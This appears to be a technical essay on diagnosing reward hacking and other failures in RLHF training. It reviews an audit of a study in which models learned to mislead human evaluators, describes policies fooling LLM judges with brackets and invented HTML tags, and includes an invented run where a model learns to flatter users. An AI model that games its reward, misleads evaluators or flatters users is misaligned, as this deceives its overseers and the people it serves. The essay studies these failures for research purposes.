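Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, and those models did become more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The researchers took the gain in accuracy as a sign that their RLHF code was correct. The gain is good evidence that the optimiser could follow a reward, but it doesn't show that the models had the information they needed.

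*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that it often removed the text needed to answer the questions. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off after 482. In the LessWrong version of the audit, Chandna and colleagues report using GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer. GPT-4o classified it as insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. It answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it was a reasonable choice for this check. A policy that answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed the rest would get about 57% right.

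The reward models were given even less information. During reinforcement learning, they received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story. They could score an argument higher for sounding better, but had hardly any way to score it higher for being true. The reward gap would therefore be positive between persuasive and clumsy arguments, but about zero between correct and wrong answers. Training would then make the arguments more persuasive and let accuracy drift.

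The models that Chandna and colleagues trained with the original code fit this pattern. Each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases, so part of the habit predated reinforcement learning.

### Did fixing the inputs remove the effect?

Chandna and colleagues then changed the experiment with the general reward model by giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts. They also prompted the policy to reason before answering and instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that don't appear in the story. In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but again left out part of the story.

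| Set-up | Story available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | First part for the policy, none for the reward model | About 52% before, about 50% after |
| All changes | Full story for both | 49% before, 72% after |
| New model and instructions only | First part for the policy, none for the reward model | Close to chance |

Access to the story clearly made a large difference to what the model could learn. But Chandna and colleagues blame the reward hacking in the simulation *entirely* on the missing information, and their last run contradicts this. The information was missing again, but accuracy didn't fall as it had in their reproduction of the original experiment, so the new model or the new instructions must have mattered too. The audit doesn't separate those two changes, partly because each run took eight large GPUs about three days.

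The audit also counts a run as reward hacking only if the proxy reward rises and accuracy falls. That is a poor test when questions have two answers and accuracy starts near 50%, because accuracy has little room to fall. A model that learns to invent better evidence for its guesses can exploit the reward while its accuracy stays the same. Detecting this would take human evaluation or a check of the evidence, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. They also reran only one of the three experiments. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the set-up was unusual, but weaker evidence that a normal one wouldn't mislead people.

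### How did the original researchers reply?

In a reply printed with the LessWrong version, Wen's team disputes that these were bugs. The team describes the flaws in the reward models as part of the design, because real judges often lack the time to check a long text. It adds that common training software truncates inputs, and that companies with less computing power may have the same problem. It also says it never prompted the models to deceive people, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception.

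The argument about hurried judges is reasonable in principle, but it fits the experiment badly. The human evaluators in the paper had three minutes and access to the story. The reward model had no access to it, so it was a worse judge than the people it stood in for. The argument also doesn't explain why the policy saw only a tenth of the story. A developer who noticed that a model couldn't find the answers to most of its training questions would presumably fix that first. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper never mentions either restriction, which makes "standard pipeline" a misleading description, whether or not the restrictions were deliberate.

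Even so, a bug here wouldn't make "reward hacking" the wrong name. If the policy gained reward through convincing but unfounded arguments, it was exploiting a reward that was flawed because the story was missing. In the sign-flip case, by contrast, the reward model scored the text correctly, but the code reversed the score. The disagreement with Wen's team is mainly about how often ordinary RLHF would produce the same result.

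The programming experiment is harder to dismiss. Its reward came from running the code on two easy tests, which are a weak check but still provide information about correctness. However, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Wen and colleagues found that incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after RLHF, and saw this as one way the model misled evaluators, but a tight length limit could also encourage dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the result, but they didn't retrain the model with longer limits to check.

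## Which fix follows from which diagnosis?

A fix has to correct the part of training that is at fault. A better reward model would not have helped in the sign-flip run, nor would a better optimiser in the story experiment. Several popular fixes can make degenerate text rarer without correcting the underlying fault.

### Repairing a reward that the policy exploits

The direct remedy for exploitation is to have people compare the policy's recent answers and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. The original comparisons rarely include text that the policy discovered later, so they can't correct the reward model's score for that text.

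New comparisons correct large errors quickly. Suppose the reward model scores gibberish 8 points above a plain answer, and a labeller prefers the plain answer. In the usual pairwise training, the size of the correction is 1 minus the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. Here that probability is σ(−8), or about 0.0003, so the correction is close to its maximum of 1. For a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by 3 points, the correction is about 0.05.

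The policy may then exploit another flaw, so developers have to repeat the process. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can be costly and describes the KL penalty as the alternative.

Sometimes the reward model is too weak, and the obvious thing to try is a larger one. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. Two runs with the smallest size, 1 billion parameters, ended about 50 and 85 nats from the starting model. Their total reward was higher, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The smallest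 reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is below chance, while the two larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%.

Where an exact check exists, it can replace the flawed reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen models on GSM8K, once with a program checking the final answer and once with a language model as judge. The larger model's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 72.9% with the program but fell to 1.9% with the judge, even though the judge could see the correct answer. Answers filled up with brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge. So showing a judge the correct answer doesn't always work, although doing so on a tenth of the prompts stabilised the meta-evaluation runs.

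### Limiting what the highest scores are worth

Developers who can't repair the reward can reduce what the policy gains from extreme scores. Fu and colleagues call their method for this Preference as Reward (PAR). It compares an answer's score with the score of a reference model's answer to the same prompt:

shaped reward = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) ).

The result is the probability the reward model assigns to the policy's answer being better than the reference answer. The curve is steepest at a difference of zero, where training starts, and flattens as the policy's scores rise. Fu's team averaged over ten reference answers by default, but using just one worked about as well.

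Suppose a good plain answer scores 3 points above the reference answer and a piece of gibberish scores 8 points above it. Their shaped rewards are 0.953 and 0.9997. The gibberish still scores higher, but by 0.047 instead of 5. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a 5-point lead offsets the penalty on 50 extra nats of divergence, while a lead of 0.047 offsets the penalty on less than half a nat. Bounding the reward therefore makes the KL penalty much more effective.

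The effect was very large in the Gemma2-2B experiment. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass through the data, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward used by PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.10% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.00% |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.67% |
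| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 66.98% |
| PAR | 70.81% |

Clipping presumably failed because its limits rise with the policy's scores. During a second training pass, PAR kept its high win rate, while the win rates of the rescaled reward and WARM declined.

PAR helps less in other set-ups. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unshaped reward, and even with PAR it ended near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, the unshaped reward did slightly better than PAR (0.84 against 0.81). Fu and colleagues suspect that PAR helps mainly by stabilising the network that predicts the score in PPO, and GRPO has no such network. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would undo some of PAR's compression.

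The easiest response to exploitation is to stop early and keep the checkpoint that the held-out judge rated highest. In Yang's medical run, that would have meant stopping near step 240 of 600. With PAR, the win rate was still high when the training reward levelled off, so the plateau could serve as a stopping signal. But stopping early doesn't fix the reward, so further training would bring the problem back.

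### When a KL penalty cannot limit exploitation

How well a KL penalty works depends partly on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. Rewards are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reference model's answers have heavy-tailed proxy rewards, then for any reward target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy meets both. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, and true quality is light-tailed, the policy's true quality can be almost the same as the reference model's.

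In the proof, the policy copies the reference model, except that it gives answers scoring above some threshold t more often. Suppose it does so with probability 10/t. These answers score at least t, so they add about 10 points to the average reward. If F(t) is the reference model's own probability of scoring above t, the KL is roughly

(10/t) · log( (10/t) / F(t) ).

The table compares a heavy tail, F(t) = e^(−√t), with a light one, F(t) = e^(−t).

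| Threshold t | Policy's answers above t | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.26 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.01 | 977 |

Gaining the extra 10 points always takes about 10 nats with the light tail, but with the heavy tail the number of nats needed falls toward zero as t grows. Replacing 10 with a larger number makes the heavy-tail gain as large as we like. In the last row, 99.999% of the answers are exactly as good as before.

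The theorem proves only that such policies exist, so training may not find them. In the last row, the reference model writes an answer above the threshold with probability e^(−1000), so a policy that learns from its own samples would need a gradual path to such answers. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They searched for high-scoring strings of tokens and calculated that using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The later gibberish attacks found much higher scores, but we can't infer a heavy tail from high scores without knowing how probable such text is.

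Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that true quality will keep rising, either. Kwa's team proves that if the errors are light-tailed and *independent* of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. But true quality eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa's team suggests that the errors there depended on quality, for example because text the reward model overrates also tends to be bad.

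One response is to replace KL with *Rényi divergence*, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. KL averages the logarithm of π/ρ over the policy's answers, whereas Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average of π/ρ, so a few extreme ratios can dominate it. That is why the last column of the table rises while KL falls. The paper proves that, for tails like the one in the table, limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward. It gives a similar bound for best-of-n sampling.

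To test this, the researchers had to create heavy tails artificially by raising rewards to powers as high as 10. At the eighth power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of answers stays the same. Under these rewards, training with a KL penalty was erratic, and a higher proxy reward did not reliably mean a higher score from a stronger reward model. Higher-order Rényi penalties reduced both problems. It is still unclear whether real reward models need these penalties.

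Another option is to change the reward. A bounded reward such as PAR can't have a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding can itself distort the goal, since a trading agent with capped rewards would ignore huge losses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to counter its tendency to overrate unfamiliar answers. The paper finds that PPO did much worse without a KL penalty when it used the ordinary reward model, but didn't need the penalty with the pessimistic one.

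### Repairing the updates

For an optimisation failure caused by a mismatch between the sampler and trainer, the best fix is to make the two agree, as Qi and colleagues did with FP16. If they can't agree exactly, developers can use importance ratios, usually with a cap. A cap of 2 on the earlier ratio of 40 stops that token from dominating its batch, but also gives it only a twentieth of its proper weight, so the average update is slightly wrong. Developers can also discard badly mismatched answers, as the LongCat team did.

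Lowering the step size helps with noise but less with bias. Suppose each update moves the policy by η times the true gradient plus a random error. After T steps, progress is proportional to ηT, while the variance of the accumulated error is proportional to η²T. Halving η and doubling T gives the same progress with half the variance. But if the updates consistently favour a stray token, that push also accumulates in proportion to ηT, and the smaller steps only delay it. (They may still help indirectly, if *Beyond Precision* is right that smaller updates suppress the mismatch.)

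Once the policy is writing garbled text, it also learns from that text, so developers should restart from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began. They should also restore the optimiser's running averages of past gradients from that checkpoint. A restart without any other change may fail again later.

### Accepting, discouraging or debugging

A useful departure needs no repair if it is confined to reasoning that nobody has to read. If people need to read it, the developer can reward readability, as DeepSeek did for language consistency. The weight on that reward determines how much accuracy training will trade for readability. With a weight of 0.1, the break-even point in the earlier example falls from 15 percentage points of accuracy to 1.5.

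A much lighter constraint is enough for neutral drift because the reward doesn't favour the unwanted text. In the idealised update with η = 0.1, a penalty of 0.05 points divides the odds of that text by about 148 over 1,000 steps. GRPO can magnify even a tiny penalty in the reward, so a weak KL penalty added separately to the loss is safer there.

Sending answers of known quality through the whole pipeline can reveal coding errors. Huang and colleagues give a suitable pair for one Reddit post. Their largest reward model scored the human-written summary at −1.66 and a rambling, repetitive continuation at −6.72. If the value that reaches the optimiser ranks them in the opposite order, the code probably has a sign error. The test should also include a small update on such a pair, to confirm that the model becomes more likely to produce the better answer.

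Other bugs leave the order intact. Many developers also use the end-of-text token as padding. Huang's team warns that training may then ignore the token, so the model never learns to stop. This could easily look like the result of a reward for long answers. Their reward model also gives a meaningful score only at that token, so they assign −1 to answers without it. A third problem is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and makes PPO's probability ratios differ from 1 before any update.

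Some bugs will get past these tests, so it also makes sense to let labellers halt a run, as Ziegler and colleagues proposed after the sign flip. An automatic halt when the judge's score drops would cover the hours when nobody is watching.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose a numerical mismatch makes a stray token more common, and the model tends to loop after writing it. A developer who blames the reward might add a repetition penalty. The loops become rarer, but the updates still raise the stray token's probability, and it may now lead to garbled text that doesn't repeat. The developer has lost the most visible warning sign, and the penalty also discourages legitimate repetition in code and tables.

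The opposite mistake is to improve the optimiser when the reward is flawed. In the idealised update, degenerate text with a reward gap of +0.5 rose from 2% to 75% of answers in 100 steps. An optimiser that makes twice as much progress per step brings it to 75% in 50 steps.

Gradient spikes invite this mistake. In the judge experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the gradient norm rose just as reward hacking began, so a spike doesn't show that the optimiser is broken. Their remedy, gradient regularisation, changes the updates by penalising large gradients. This steers the policy away from sharp peaks, where a small change in its parameters would greatly change the reward. If true quality changes gradually, a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error. For the smaller model, accuracy averaged 41.0% with gradient regularisation, 24.2% with a KL penalty and 20.7% with neither. An optimiser-side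 fix had reduced exploitation. (It wouldn't help with a broad region of overrated text, as the researchers acknowledge.)

The success of a KL penalty is just as ambiguous. It charges for exploitation, pulls neutral drift back, counteracts some of the damage from bad updates and discourages useful departures as well. If the odd text disappears, any of the four explanations could still be right. What happens to the scores is more informative, compared with the same run without the penalty:

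| Cause | Proxy reward with the penalty | Held-out judgement with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Lower | Higher |
| Optimisation failure | Higher | Higher |
| Useful departure | Lower | Lower |
| Neutral drift | Little change | Little change |

An overly strong penalty lowers both scores whatever the cause, because it also prevents ordinary learning. In Ackermann's experiments, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% when a program checked answers exactly. A developer who adds the penalty as a precaution may lose a similar amount of accuracy for no benefit.

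### A worked diagnosis

In this invented run, a developer trains a chat model with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.05. At step 400, she notices answers that end in long strings of praise for the user. The judge score is the policy's win rate against the reference model. The last column gives the average absolute difference per token between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities. She calculates the reward gap afterwards from saved answers.

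| Step | Total reward | Raw reward | KL | Judge score | Degenerate answers | Reward gap | Sampler-trainer difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2 | 58% | 1% | +0.5 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 5 | 66% | 2% | +0.9 | 0.002 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 10 | 61% | 8% | +1.4 | 0.003 |
| 400 | 1.80 | 2.80 | 20 | 44% | 31% | +1.6 | 0.006 |

When reward rises while evaluations fall, Verma recommends looking first at the reward's components, which are already in the log. Here the total is the raw reward minus 0.05 times the KL. The raw reward and the KL have both risen throughout, while the judge score has fallen since step 200. That suggests exploitation, but a bug or a biased judge could also be involved.

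She tests the pipeline in a few minutes by sending through ten good answers and ten bad ones, including blank text and random tokens. The good answers get higher rewards, and a small update makes them more likely, so a flipped sign is not the problem.

Scoring saved answers takes about an hour. At step 400, answers with the praise score 1.6 points higher than normal answers to the same prompts. The praise itself raises the reward, since cutting it out lowers the score by 1.5 points on average, while cutting an equally long stretch of ordinary text lowers it by 0.2.

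The sampler-trainer difference has tripled, which could mean that the updates are going wrong. To check, she runs the sampler and the trainer on a fixed set of 500 ordinary answers, with the checkpoints from steps 200 and 400. The difference is 0.002 at both checkpoints. The increase therefore comes from the new text, not from a general loss of agreement, but it could still be distorting the updates on that text.

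Next she pays people to compare 100 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair includes the praise and the other doesn't. They prefer the answer without it in 93 pairs, so the low score isn't just a quirk of the judge.

Retraining is the most expensive check, so she does it last. She starts two new runs from step 200. One uses 32-bit arithmetic in the sampler, and 29% of its answers are degenerate by step 400, nearly as many as before. The other keeps the original arithmetic but uses a reward model retrained on 1,000 new comparisons of the policy's answers. At step 400, only 1% of its answers contain the praise, the gap is −1.3 under the new reward model, and the judge score is 71%. The diagnosis is exploitation, and she should continue the second run.

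In the repaired run, 3% of answers switch briefly into German, up from 2% at step 200. Over 100 pairs, these answers score 0.05 points higher than normal ones on average, with a standard error of 0.1, and people prefer them in 49 pairs. The switching could be neutral drift, a slightly useful habit or the beginning of another exploit. If the true gap is 0.05, she would need about 1,600 pairs for it to be two standard errors above zero. She could reasonably add a light penalty for switching languages before she knows the cause, or leave the habit alone and measure it again at the next checkpoint.
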